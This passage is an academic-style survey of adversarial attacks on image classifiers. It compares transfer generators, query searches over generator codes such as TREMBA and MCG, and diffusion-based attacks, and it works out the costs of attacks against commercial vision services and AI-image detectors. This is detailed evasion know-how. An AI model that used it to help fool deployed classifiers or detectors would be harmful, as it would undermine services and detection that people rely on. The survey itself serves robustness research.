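$$\min_\theta\ \frac{f_\ell(x')\cdot f_\ell(x)}{\|f_\ell(x')\|_2\ \|f_\ell(x)\|_2}$$

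Doubling every feature would count as a large change for LTP, but it leaves the cosine at 1. BIA therefore has to change the features' proportions, though it can still do this mostly through one channel. If a layer has 512 features, all equal to 1, raising one of them to 100 lowers the cosine to 0.26. This may be why BIA, like LTP, tends to produce the same pattern for every image.

Random normalisation, an optional step, randomly changes the brightness and contrast of both images before they enter the surrogate. This is meant to imitate other datasets, since the spread of pixel values in ImageNet is about twice that in SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The table shows accuracy after attacks with VGG-16 as the surrogate, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

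| Test data | No attack | CDA | BIA | BIA with random normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 66.4% | 57.4% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3% | 32.4% | 22.5% | 20.8% |
| STL-10 | 77.6% | 72.9% | 69.5% | 67.6% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 96.0% | 92.2% | 90.4% | 88.0% |

BIA greatly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 but had little effect on house numbers, so success on one unfamiliar task does little to predict success on another. Its loss was also not always better than CDA's. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, the basic version of BIA left an average accuracy of 66.7% on these four datasets, compared with 65.1% for CDA. Adding random normalisation to BIA lowered its average to 62.9%.

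### One channel per generator

Nakka and Alahi responded to the single-pattern problem by giving each generator one channel to attack. Their method, NAT, keeps the squared distance from LTP but applies it only to channel $j$:

$$\max_{\theta_j}\ \big\| f_\ell^{\,j}(x') - f_\ell^{\,j}(x) \big\|_2^2$$

They used the 512-channel layer of VGG-16 that LTP attacks. Training 512 generators in full would have been too expensive, so they proceeded in three steps:

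1. They trained one generator per channel on about 3% of the ImageNet training set, which took 15 minutes each, or 128 hours in total.
2. They ranked the generators by how well they transferred to a second classifier, DenseNet-121.
3. They trained the top 40 on the full training set.

They then tested the generators on 41 ImageNet models, far more than earlier studies used. In the last column, an attack counts as successful if any of the ten highest-ranked generators changes the label.

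| Models under attack | GAP | CDA | BIA | LTP | NAT, one generator | NAT, ten generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional | 59.2% | 60.9% | 64.8% | 71.5% | 84.0% | 93.9% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient | 27.2% | 34.2% | 32.7% | 35.4% | 53.6% | 74.1% |
| 7 transformers | 16.0% | 17.9% | 18.9% | 15.5% | 25.0% | 44.9% |

In all three groups, attacking one well-chosen channel worked better than attacking the whole layer. This fits the finding that LTP, which attacks the whole layer, concentrates on one channel anyway. LTP's channel is one that is easy to change in VGG-16, whereas NAT can target a channel that matters to other models.

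The gain on transformers was uneven. NAT's first generator reached 31.6% on DaViT but only 18.0% on the standard ViT-B/16, slightly below BIA's 19.2%. NAT also benefited because Nakka and Alahi ranked its generators using DenseNet-121, one of the 16 convolutional models in the test. The benefit seems to have been modest, since the results with all 40 generators fell by only about one to two points when the ranking used VGG-16 alone.

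The ten-generator results are for a different kind of attack. To find out which of the ten images worked, an attacker has to query the target model. Submitting all ten without finding out would be enough if one success were useful and the failures did no harm.

### Transformers as surrogates

All the generators in the NAT comparison used a convolutional surrogate. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, instead used two vision transformers, DINO and MAE, both trained on ImageNet images without labels. DINO was trained to give matching features to different views of the same image, which favours overall shape, while MAE was trained to fill in hidden parts of an image, which favours texture.

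A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and computes a query, a key and a value for each. Comparing queries with keys determines how much information each patch takes from the others, and the values carry that information. The attack, dSVA, works on the keys of DINO and the queries of MAE in the second-to-last layer. If $F_D$ and $F_M$ are these features, the loss is

$$\lambda\cos\big(S_D \odot F_D(x),\ S_D \odot F_D(x')\big) + (1-\lambda)\cos\big(S_M \odot F_M(x),\ S_M \odot F_M(x')\big)$$

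The maps $S_D$ and $S_M$ give more weight to the patches that each transformer attends to most. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entrywise multiplication, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

Wu and colleagues tested dSVA on six convolutional networks, five transformers or hybrids, and Mixer, which uses neither design. They also ran the older losses with an ordinary transformer, ViT-B/16, as the surrogate. The table shows the average rate over all 12 models and the rate on Swin-B, one of the transformers.

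| Loss | Surrogate | Average of 12 models | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | VGG-19 | 45.4% | 16.5% |
| BIA | VGG-19 | 52.0% | 19.4% |
| CDA | DenseNet-169 | 64.3% | 26.9% |
| BIA | DenseNet-169 | 54.8% | 17.4% |
| CDA | ViT-B/16 | 75.6% | 62.1% |
| BIA | ViT-B/16 | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| dSVA | DINO only | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| dSVA | MAE only | 66.4% | 47.4% |
| dSVA | DINO and MAE | 79.5% | 59.8% |

Most of the improvement on Swin-B came from using a transformer as the surrogate. With the 2019 CDA loss, changing the surrogate from VGG-19 to ViT-B/16 raised the result from 16.5% to 62.1%, slightly more than the full dSVA. CDA with this one transformer also averaged about 10 points more than dSVA with either of its transformers alone. The full dSVA averaged 4 points more than CDA, but it used two surrogates, and the comparison does not include CDA with two.

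The rule that middle layers transfer better than outputs comes from convolutional surrogates, and these results show that it does not hold for every network. With ViT-B/16, the output-based CDA loss was almost three times as effective as BIA's feature loss. The choice of transformer also matters, however. Wu and colleagues find that features from DINO and MAE work better than those of an ordinary transformer under the same dSVA loss.

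### Doing without a target model

The method in *Generating adversarial examples without specifying a target model* (Yang et al., 2021) is also based on using several surrogates at once, although it appears to use none. It trains a generator against a classifier that has two alternative convolutional blocks and two alternative fully connected blocks. For each batch of images, the classifier uses one block of each type, chosen at random with equal probability, so the generator is trained against four combinations.

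The AWTM method is based on AdvGAN. An encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers, which the generator turns into an altered image.

The attacker needs no queries but must train a surrogate on the same data as the target model, so Yang et al. call the attack grey-box. *GENADA* also recommends a surrogate with the same training set as the target and, ideally, a similar architecture. An attacker can easily get a public dataset such as CIFAR-10, but a company's private data may be as hard to obtain as its model.

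On MNIST, AWTM succeeded on 81.8% of images against a simple fully connected network, 77.8% against LeNet (a small convolutional network) and 38.5% against ResNet-18. The fully connected network was also the weakest classifier, with only 82.8% accuracy on clean digits. When AdvGAN was trained against one of the other two networks, its success rates against ResNet-18 were only 8.9% and 16.7%. A changing surrogate therefore seems to help, as joint training did for ATNs.

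On CIFAR-10, AWTM reached 75% to 88% on three networks, but FGSM examples transferred from one of the other two networks did better in all six combinations, at 86% to 90%. The methods did not share a perturbation budget, so neither comparison is quite fair. Still, the CIFAR-10 results give an attacker little reason to train this generator instead of using a single gradient step on an ordinary surrogate.

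### A common benchmark

These methods are hard to compare from their own papers because the surrogates, perturbation limits and test models vary. The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests more than a hundred transfer attacks on the same 1,000 images, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. It runs them against five defences and eight ordinary models, including ResNet-50, the usual surrogate.

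GE-AdvGAN changes how AdvGAN trains its generator. It varies the frequency content of the altered image to make several versions, computes the surrogate's gradient for these versions, and uses the gradient's sign to update the generator. Training on varied versions should make the perturbation depend less on details that affect only the surrogate.

The table gives untargeted success rates for some of the generators and per-image attacks. The last two columns give the rates against a standard vision transformer and an adversarially trained model.

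| Attack | Kind | Average of 13 | ViT | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | Per-image | 91.2% | 90.6% | 60.9% |
| DRA | Per-image, with a fine-tuned surrogate | 86.4% | 75.3% | 70.8% |
| MEF | Per-image | 77.5% | 68.4% | 47.6% |
| LTP | Generator | 75.1% | 53.5% | 41.1% |
| CDA | Generator | 69.6% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| dSVA | Generator | 58.5% | 56.3% | 42.5% |
| GE-AdvGAN | Generator | 52.2% | 18.1% | 41.2% |
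| Iterated FGSM with momentum | Per-image | 38.3% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| Iterated FGSM | Per-image | 27.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% |

LTP and CDA far outperformed basic per-image attacks, but not the best recent ones. OPS averages gradients over many random changes to the image and the surrogate. MEF searches for perturbations that still work when the image changes slightly. DRA first fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images more closely.

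Wang and colleagues warn that comparing attacks from different categories can be misleading, because an attacker can often combine them. For instance, DRA's improved surrogate could in principle be used to train a generator. The averages also don't reflect how much computation each attack needs, and some of the strongest per-image attacks need many gradient evaluations for each image. The table shows which attack succeeded most often in this set-up, but not whether per-image attacks are inherently better at transferring.

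In the adversarially trained column, the generator attack LTP scores 41.1%, but plain iterated FGSM, which transfers poorly, scores 39.7%. The benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, so most of the FGSM score is probably the model's ordinary error rate. If so, LTP achieved almost nothing against this model.

The rankings also depend on the set-up. LTP fooled a Swin transformer on only 17.9% of images in the NAT tests, but on 94.1% here. The larger budget and different surrogate probably account for much of the gap. However, dSVA scored 53.1% on Swin in this benchmark, below the 59.8% that Wu and colleagues report at a smaller budget. A generator's transfer rate therefore means little without the surrogate, budget and test model.

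### Transfer with a chosen label

A targeted attack has to push the unknown model towards one particular class, and here the surrogate's peculiarities do even more harm. TTP builds on CDA but uses pictures of the target class instead of a label. It trains the generator to make the surrogate's output for an altered image match its output for one of these pictures, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

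$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same, and grows as they differ more. TTP also trains on transformed copies of the clean images, and adds a term that compares how similar images are to their neighbours. It aims to make the altered images resemble the target class as a group, not just cross a decision boundary.

M3D starts from the theoretical result that how well an attack transfers depends on its error on the surrogate and on how much different models can disagree about the altered images. It therefore trains two classifiers to disagree as much as possible about these images, while training the generator to make both classifiers agree and output the target class. In the earlier example of two linear classifiers, the perturbation that fooled both did not change the inputs they disagreed about. Training against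 classifiers that disagree pushes M3D's generator towards similar solutions.

The table shows the benchmark's results for targeted attacks, including AIM, the generator that takes a guiding image.

| Attack | Kind | Average of 13 | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | Per-image | 56.6% | 80.5% | 41.5% | 0.2% |
| M3D | Generator | 46.8% | 89.2% | 32.5% | 0.2% |
| Everywhere | Per-image | 41.3% | 64.2% | 23.0% | 0.2% |
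| TTP | Generator | 29.9% | 71.8% | 8.0% | 0.2% |
| AIM | Generator | 23.2% | 51.6% | 12.2% | 0.1% |

M3D did better than TTP on every ordinary model. It also did better than L2T on VGG-16, but L2T had a higher average. L2T searches for the best combination of image transformations at each step. Everywhere attacks many small regions of the image at once.

On the adversarially trained model, targeted success was at most 0.3% for every attack except OPS, for which 45.2% was reported. That figure is odd because OPS reached only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. A mistake in how the benchmark counted successes would explain it, and the figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

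### Defended models and the need to retrain

Adversarial training gives much weaker protection against untargeted attacks when it uses single-step examples instead of PGD examples. Wu and colleagues report that the dSVA attack fooled six adversarially trained ImageNet models on 52.5% to 89.1% of images, but several of those models had been trained on single-step examples.

Nakka and Salzmann tested both kinds with perturbations limited to 16 levels. With SqueezeNet as the surrogate, LTP raised the error rate of models with ensemble adversarial training by 33.7 points on average, but that of a PGD-trained ResNet-50 by only 3.3 points. GAP and CDA raised the PGD-trained model's error rate slightly more, by 5.8 and 5.4 points. A network trained to remove noise from its own features was also hard to attack, and LTP raised its error rate by 7.1 points.

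Both of the harder models already misclassified more than half of the clean images, so the attack had fewer correct answers to change. Of the images each model classified correctly, LTP caused errors on only about 7% for the PGD-trained model, compared with about 45% for the ensemble-trained model. Nakka and Salzmann reasonably consider such defences poorly suited to practical use because of their high error rates.

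An attacker who wants any wrong label from an undefended convolutional ImageNet classifier, and who has a good surrogate such as DenseNet-121, therefore mostly doesn't need to retrain. The case for skipping retraining is much weaker for targeted attacks and for transformers, where the attacker has to guess the right family of surrogate. Retraining directly against a PGD-trained model might help, but AdvGAN had little success against such a model on MNIST even with white-box access.

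An attacker without queries also has to choose settings without testing them on the target. In the CDA experiments at a limit of 16 levels, slightly blurring the generator's output before clipping raised the fooling rate on one adversarially trained model from 69.3% to 85.2%, but lowered it on an ordinary ResNet-152 from 98.9% to 93.6%. When Zhang and colleagues tried the same blur on undefended classifiers for other tasks, average accuracy under attack rose from 66.0% to 77.8%. To decide whether to blur, the attacker would need to know whether the target model has a defence. With a few queries, the attacker could test which version works better.

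## Searching the generator's input code with queries to the target model

An attacker can use queries to choose among finished images, such as the blurred and sharp versions of one generator's output or the ten images from NAT's ten generators. Hybrid attacks keep a generator trained on surrogate models and use queries to adjust a small part of it to the target model. This part is usually a code, a short list of numbers that controls the generator's output. The attacker doesn't have to train a distilled copy of the target model, but has to query the target again for every new image.

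### TREMBA

The attack in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, known as TREMBA, splits the generator into two halves. An encoder $E$ compresses the image $x$ into a code $z = E(x)$, and a decoder $D$ turns the code into a perturbation:

$$\delta = \epsilon \tanh(D(z))$$

For ImageNet, the code has 1,568 numbers, compared with 150,528 values in the image. The attacker trains both halves against surrogate models with white-box access. The loss is the same difference in logits that AdvGAN uses, except that it keeps falling until the wrong class leads by 200 instead of stopping at zero. A wide lead on the surrogates makes the perturbation more likely to transfer to the target.

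To attack an image, the attacker first tries the encoder's own code on the target model. If that fails, a natural evolution strategy (NES) searches for a better one. This is the same kind of gradient estimate that Ilyas and colleagues applied to pixels. Each step works as follows:

1. The attacker adds random noise to the code 20 times, which gives $z + \sigma u_1$ to $z + \sigma u_{20}$.
2. The decoder turns each code into a perturbation, and the attacker queries the target model with the 20 altered images.
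3. From each answer, the attacker computes a loss $L_k$. For an untargeted attack, this is the true class's lead over the strongest other class.
4. The code moves away from noise that raised the loss and towards noise that lowered it:

$$z \leftarrow z - \frac{\eta}{b\,\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{b} L_k\, u_k$$

Here $b$ is 20 and $\eta$ is the step size. The formula does not use the target model's gradient, and class probabilities are enough to compute $L_k$, because the difference between two logits equals the difference between the corresponding log probabilities.

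TREMBA usually needs more than the single forward pass that made generators attractive. Each search step takes 20 passes through the decoder and 20 queries, and the search starts again for each image. A single pass is enough only when the encoder's first code already produces a perturbation that fools the target model, which takes one query to check.

### Why a short code needs fewer queries

Random directions give a poor estimate of a long gradient. If the loss is roughly linear nearby, and the attacker subtracts its average, an estimate from $b$ directions in $n$ dimensions has a cosine with the true gradient of about

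$$\sqrt{\frac{b}{n+b}}$$

The cosine between the estimated and true gradients is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one. With 20 queries, it is about 0.012 for the pixels of an ImageNet picture and 0.11 for TREMBA's code. A search over pixels would need about 1,900 queries per step to do as well.

A short code is useful only if the decoder can turn it into the right perturbations. AutoZOOM, an earlier attack, also searches a code, but its decoder learned to reproduce ordinary images rather than to fool a classifier. In targeted attacks on four ImageNet models, it succeeded on 26% to 32% of images, while a plain search over pixels succeeded on 94% to 98%. When Huang and Zhang shortened AutoZOOM's code, its untargeted attacks got worse too.

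Suppose that, in the earlier example with two linear classifiers, training on the surrogate $w = (2, -1, 1, -2)$ produced a decoder with a two-number code. One number moves the first and last inputs in opposite directions, and the other does the same for the two middle inputs. With $\epsilon = 0.6$, the best code for $w$ leaves the target model $v = (2, 1, -1, -2)$ with a score of 0.8, so the attack fails. Reversing the sign of the second number lowers the target's score to −1.6, so the attack succeeds. The attacker has to search only two dimensions instead of four, and changes in both can lower the target's score.

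### TREMBA's results

Huang and Zhang compared TREMBA with a plain NES search over pixels and with an NES search that started from a PGD perturbation made on the surrogates. The table gives the average number of queries per image. Success rates were between 90% and 100% throughout.

| Attack | Target model | Plain search | Search from a transferred perturbation | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | Same architecture as the surrogate | 4,380 | 2,113 | 1,064 |
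| MNIST, untargeted | Different convolutional network | 5,428 | 4,691 | 1,359 |
| MNIST, untargeted | Fully connected network | 1,183 | 818 | 470 |
| ImageNet, targeted | VGG-19 | 12,283 | 6,854 | 853 |
| ImageNet, targeted | ResNet-34 | 14,418 | 8,737 | 1,206 |
| ImageNet, targeted | DenseNet-121 | 12,538 | 8,627 | 1,124 |
| ImageNet, targeted | MobileNet v2 | 10,276 | 9,375 | 1,210 |

Each search could use up to 50,000 queries. If a method succeeded on fewer images than the most successful method, its average includes 50,000 queries for each image in the shortfall, so that it doesn't look efficient by failing on the hard images. This has a large effect even when success rates are close. On the first MNIST model, TREMBA's successful attacks took about 740 queries on average, and counting failures raised the average to 1,064.

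The perturbation budget was 0.2 for MNIST and 8/255 for ImageNet, where the target class was tench, a freshwater fish. TREMBA's perturbations for this class contained patterns like fish scales, while PGD's looked like noise. Untargeted attacks on the same four ImageNet models needed far fewer queries, averaging 61 to 183 for TREMBA and 872 to 1,255 for plain search.

The generator was trained with a budget of 8/255, but it still beat the other methods when the attacker replaced $\epsilon$ in the formula with 0.02 or 0.04. Changing the target class is harder because TREMBA needs a separate generator for each class. Huang and Zhang suggest using a class-conditional generator to avoid this.

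Adversarially trained models were harder to attack, even though the surrogates were adversarially trained too. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, TREMBA succeeded on 42.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 49.6% of ImageNet images. AutoZOOM, the best rival on both datasets, reached 33.7% and 38.8% and used more queries. On ImageNet, optimising the starting code on the surrogate before querying the target cut TREMBA's average number of queries from 5,985 to 4,771.

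Huang and Zhang also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and at most 500 queries per image. Any new top label counted as a success. In one example, the label for a picture of a shark became "green". TREMBA succeeded on nine of ten images with an average of eight queries, while plain search succeeded on seven with an average of 245 queries. The reduction in queries is more convincing than the difference in success, which is only two images.

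### The Meta Conditional Generator

TREMBA carries no information from one attack to the next. *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats the attack on each image as a separate task and trains a generator that can adapt quickly to a new task. The generator, called the Meta Conditional Generator (MCG), takes an image and a random vector and outputs a perturbation, so it can produce many perturbations for the same image.

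The attacker first trains MCG to imitate PGD perturbations made on one surrogate model. Meta-training then uses the same surrogate and many images. For each of 16 images, the attacker copies the generator's weights $\varphi$ and takes four gradient steps towards fooling the surrogate on that image, which gives new weights $\varphi_i$. The original weights then move part of the way towards the average of the copies:

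$$\varphi \leftarrow \varphi + \beta\,\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}(\varphi_i - \varphi)$$

Repeating this should lead to weights from which a few steps are enough for any new image. Attacking the target model then takes three stages:

1. The attacker fine-tunes the last three layers of the surrogate to match the target model's scores on images from earlier attacks and on the new clean image.
2. The generator takes a few gradient steps against the updated surrogate for the new image.
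3. An ordinary query attack starts from the generator's perturbation and improves it if necessary.

The first stage resembles dynamic distillation, but it makes only one new query, for the clean image, and otherwise uses answers the attacker already has. The table shows how often MCG's starting perturbation fooled two ImageNet models on the first attempt, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 0.05.

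| Version of the generator | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to imitate PGD | 35.2% | 46.1% |
| Meta-trained | 56.8% | 70.0% |
| Meta-trained and fine-tuned for each image | 57.9% | 70.4% |
| The same, with the surrogate updated from the target model's answers | 60.1% | 71.3% |

Most of the gain came from meta-training, while adapting to the image and the target model added only 1.3 to 3.3 points. Meta-learning may not have caused even the larger gain, because meta-training was also the first stage to train the generator on a loss for fooling the classifier. A fair test would compare MCG with a generator trained on the same loss without meta-learning.

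### Square, a search without a generator

*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) surveys 20 black-box attacks, including TREMBA and Square, a simpler method that appeared 12 days after TREMBA, in November 2019. Square first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each changing the pixel values by the maximum allowed. It then repeatedly changes the colour of a randomly placed square and keeps the change only if it helps the attack. Square needs scores from the target model but no generator, surrogate or gradient estimate.

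Yin and colleagues retested TREMBA with their own single surrogate and a limit of 10,000 queries. They compared it directly only with MCG combined with CG-Attack, which transfers some of a generator's learned parameters and updates the rest with queries. However, they also ran Square on the same models, so its results can be compared with TREMBA's. The table gives the average number of queries for successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets.

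| Goal | Target model | TREMBA | Square | Square started from MCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | ResNet-18 | 665 (100%) | 73 (100%) | 32 (100%) |
| Untargeted | VGG-16 | 160 (99.1%) | 83 (100%) | 25 (100%) |
| Untargeted | Wide ResNet-50 | 698 (99.0%) | 136 (100%) | 60 (100%) |
| Untargeted | Inception v3 | 1,233 (96.9%) | 211 (99.4%) | 124 (100%) |
| Targeted | ResNet-18 | 3,197 (81.4%) | 1,098 (100%) | 798 (100%) |
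| Targeted | VGG-16 | 2,494 (91.1%) | 1,113 (100%) | 784 (100%) |
| Targeted | Wide ResNet-50 | 5,141 (60.2%) | 1,679 (99.7%) | 1,149 (100%) |
| Targeted | Inception v3 | 9,462 (13.3%) | 1,789 (99.0%) | 1,455 (99.7%) |

Square beat TREMBA in all eight cases without using a generator. An attacker with a good surrogate still gains from a generator, since starting Square from MCG's perturbation cut the average number of queries by 41% to 70% for untargeted attacks and by 19% to 32% for targeted attacks.

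TREMBA did much better in its original tests, which used four surrogates. Two of these, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, are closely related to the target models VGG-19 and ResNet-34, and Huang and Zhang found that adding surrogates helped. The lower query limit also matters, because TREMBA's few successes against Inception v3 took around 9,400 queries. More of its attacks would probably have succeeded with a limit of 50,000.

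Still, 13.3% is a poor result on a model that Square fooled 99% of the time, and it suggests what can go wrong when the surrogate is unlike the target model. Suppose the target model in the linear example is $(2, 1, 1, -2)$ and $\epsilon$ is 0.4. Lowering both middle inputs and changing the outer ones brings the score to −0.4, which changes the label. But the decoder can only move the middle inputs in opposite directions, and those changes cancel on this model, so no code gets the score below 0.4, however many queries the attacker sends. A search over pixels has no such limit, and an attack like Square can recover from a bad starting point.

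MCG was less affected by a change of classes. After training on CIFAR-10, it roughly halved the average number of queries Square needed on three of four CIFAR-100 models, for example from 104 to 48. On 100 images sent to Imagga, a commercial image-tagging service, MCG raised Square's success rate from 49% to 69% and that of SignHunter, another query attack, from 51% to 82%. An attack succeeded if it removed an image's top three labels within 500 queries.

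On CIFAR-10, Square started from MCG averaged 30 to 58 queries for untargeted attacks on four models and always succeeded. RIBA, the 2026 attack without a generator, needed 107 queries at about the same budget, though on a different model.

### Adversarially trained target models

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested TREMBA on 5,000 ImageNet images, using ordinary models as surrogates and a perturbation budget of 4/255, half that of the original ImageNet tests. TREMBA changed the label on 89.6% of images for an ordinary ResNet-50 but on only 3.6% for an adversarially trained one, where Square reached 16.1%. Against a Swin-L transformer, a much stronger defended model, TREMBA's rate fell to 1.3% and Square's to 8.7%.

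These results look far worse than the 49.6% that Huang and Zhang reported for a defended ImageNet model. The smaller budget is one reason, and the surrogates are probably another, because Huang and Zhang trained their generator on a defended model of the same family. Djilani and colleagues found that robust surrogates raised success against robust target models by about 6 points on average across the attacks they tested, but lowered TREMBA's success on an ordinary ResNet-50 from 89.6% to 67.5%. Before training the generator, an attacker therefore has to guess whether the target model has a defence, and searching the code does not fully make up for a wrong guess.

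MCG shows the same weakness. Starting Square Attack from MCG's perturbation reduced the average number of queries by only 8% and 17% on two adversarially trained ResNet-50s, and the success rates did not change. The surrogate in these tests was an ordinary ResNet-50.

### Generators that never learned to attack

An attacker can avoid a mismatched surrogate by searching the input code of a generator trained only to make realistic images. AdvFlow uses NES to search the code of a normalizing flow, a generator whose steps can also run in reverse. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) notes that AdvFlow needs many queries. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) also searches a generative model's codes without gradients or a surrogate.

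*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to Stable Diffusion, which makes an image by removing noise from a code step by step. The attack runs the clean image backwards through the last five steps and then forwards again. It searches the code once at the start and once after each step. Each search uses 60 or 120 queries, for a total of up to 360 or 720 per image.

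The best version reduced the average accuracy of 11 ImageNet models from 89.4% to 21.3% with 360 queries and to 12.1% with 720. Search methods that change every number in the code at once, such as NES, did best, while a method that changes one number at a time left accuracy at 70.8%. Square was between them, at 24.1%. Its coloured squares suit the way convolutional networks process pixels, but this advantage may not carry over to codes.

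The attack also reduced the average accuracy of four adversarially trained models from 83.2% to 9.6%. This is consistent with the RobustBlack results, because the diffusion attack doesn't limit how much each pixel can change. The four models are also older Inception networks, and three of them use ensemble training, a defence that LTP bypassed fairly easily.

Searching a code can help an attacker even without queries. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov et al., 2026) uses a surrogate's gradients to search the code of Stable Diffusion's image compressor, whose decoder tends to produce smooth changes. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a soft limit of 16/255, the resulting images fooled the vision transformer ViT-B/16 71.3% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the best other attack tested. A query search could also start from such an image, which would help most where attacks built on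 a convolutional surrogate transfer poorly to a transformer.

### When the target model returns only labels

TREMBA's search depends on small differences between scores. With labels alone, all 20 answers in a step are usually the same, so the update has no useful direction. The substitute score of Ilyas and colleagues would provide a direction, but computing it takes extra queries that would offset much of TREMBA's reduction in queries. The generator's first perturbation can still be used without scores, since one label shows whether it succeeded. In untargeted attacks, MCG's starting perturbation fooled most of the ordinary models it was tested on for more than half the images.

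Chen and colleagues compared searches with and without scores on ResNet-50. The label-only attack starts with an image the model already assigns to a different class, then gradually moves it closer to the clean image while keeping the label wrong. With 360 queries, the model's accuracy was 37.9% under the label-only attack and 20.8% under the search that used scores. With 720 queries, it was 39.4% and 10.3%, respectively.

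More queries made the label-only result worse, and after 7,200 queries the model's accuracy had risen to 45.2%. The extra queries brought the altered images closer to the originals and improved their quality, but left them right at the decision boundary. Many then returned to their original class when rounding to 256 brightness levels changed them slightly. Stopping a little further from the boundary might prevent this, but it would change the image more.

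## When the training cost pays off, for attackers and for defenders

Searching a generator's code adds computing time for every image. A plain generator avoids this search. It takes hours to train, but can then alter each image in a fraction of a second. A per-image attack needs no preparation, but takes just as long for each new image. Which method is faster overall depends on how many images the attacker wants to alter.

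### The break-even point

Let $T$ be the time needed to train the generator, $t_G$ the time it then takes per image, and $t_A$ the time a per-image attack takes. The generator becomes the cheaper choice once the attacker needs at least

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{T}{t_A - t_G} \right\rceil$$

images, where the half-brackets mean rounding up.

Awad and colleagues measured these times for their generator, Tricker, and for two per-image attacks, MIG and MuMoDIG. Against the detector D³, training Tricker took an average of 32.8 passes through the training images at 292 seconds each, for a total of 9,578 seconds, or about 2 hours 40 minutes. MIG took 15.78 seconds per image and the trained generator took 0.013 seconds, so the generator saves 15.77 seconds per image and makes up its training time after 608 images.

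| Detector | Training time | MIG, per image | Break-even | MuMoDIG, per image | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D³ | 2.7 hours | 15.78 s | 608 | 5.55 s | 1,730 |
| RINE | 2.8 hours | 7.79 s | 1,296 | 2.16 s | 4,693 |
| SPAI | 3.2 hours | 8.85 s | 1,322 | 2.35 s | 4,998 |
| GramNet | 0.8 hours | 0.37 s | 7,956 | 0.49 s | 5,954 |

GramNet is a small network whose gradients are cheap to compute. This makes both kinds of attack faster, but it helps the per-image attacks more. A rough model shows why. Suppose one gradient through the target model takes $g$ seconds, and the generator's own share of a training step takes $o$ seconds per image. If training processes $M$ images in total and the per-image attack computes $k$ gradients for each image, then

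$$N \approx \frac{M(g+o)}{kg} = \frac{M}{k}\left(1 + \frac{o}{g}\right)$$

If the target model requires a lot of computation, $o/g$ is small and the break-even point $N$ is close to $M/k$, however slow the model is. If the target requires little computation, the generator's own computation dominates the training time, and $N$ rises.

In this model, the break-even point also depends heavily on which attack the generator is compared with. Training against D³ processed about 131,000 images, counting repeats. The generator would break even after at least 656 images against an attack that uses 200 gradients per image, but only after at least 13,000 against ten-step PGD. Awad and colleagues did not time PGD, although it was nearly as effective with white-box access. The detectors caught 2.9% of its images on average, compared with 0.7% of the generator's.

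An attacker who accepts worse images can break even sooner. In the RINE test where the success rate reached nearly 99% by the third pass, later training mostly improved image quality. Stopping after three passes would take 690 seconds and lower the break-even point against MIG from 1,296 images to 89.

These figures exclude the time spent on choosing settings and on failed training runs. The attacker also has to wait 16 seconds for the first image with MIG, and 2 hours 40 minutes with a generator trained against D³.

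### Many target models, few images each

The 608 images must all come from attacks on a single target model. With $m$ target models and $n$ images for each, the per-image attack takes $m\,n\,t_A$ seconds and the generators take $m\,(T + n\,t_G)$. The number of models cancels out, so the generators are faster only if $n$ itself reaches the break-even point.

Suppose an attacker wants 100 altered images for each of 50 models, each model needing as much compute as D³. The total of 5,000 images is far above the break-even point of 608 for a single model, but MIG would still finish in about 22 hours, while training 50 generators would take about five and a half days. An attacker with few images per model never breaks even, however many models there are. An attacker with black-box access also has to send a new set of queries for each distilled copy.

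Awad and colleagues trained a separate generator for each of 20 combinations of detector and image-making model, which took about 47 hours in total by their timings. Each combination had 2,000 test images. At the measured speeds, the generators alter all 40,000 images in nine minutes, while MIG takes 91 hours and MuMoDIG takes 29. Including training, the generators are faster than MIG but slower than MuMoDIG.

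Reusing generators changes the result. Most of the generators also worked on pictures from image-making models they had not been trained on, so one per detector might have been enough, though with a lower success rate. Training four generators would have taken about nine and a half hours. A class-conditional generator also saves training when the attacker wants several target classes. Changing the target model is more likely to require new training, unless the new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one or the perturbations happen to transfer.

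### AdvGAN's run times

Xiao and colleagues timed AdvGAN on 1,000 images. It took less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an optimisation-based attack. They mention that AdvGAN also needs training time but do not say how much.

These figures leave out the training time, so they aren't enough to calculate when AdvGAN becomes faster overall. If training took one hour, an assumption for illustration, AdvGAN would take less total time than the optimisation-based attack after at most about 330 images. Compared with FGSM, AdvGAN saves at most 0.06 milliseconds per image, so the attacker would need at least 60 million images to make up the hour.

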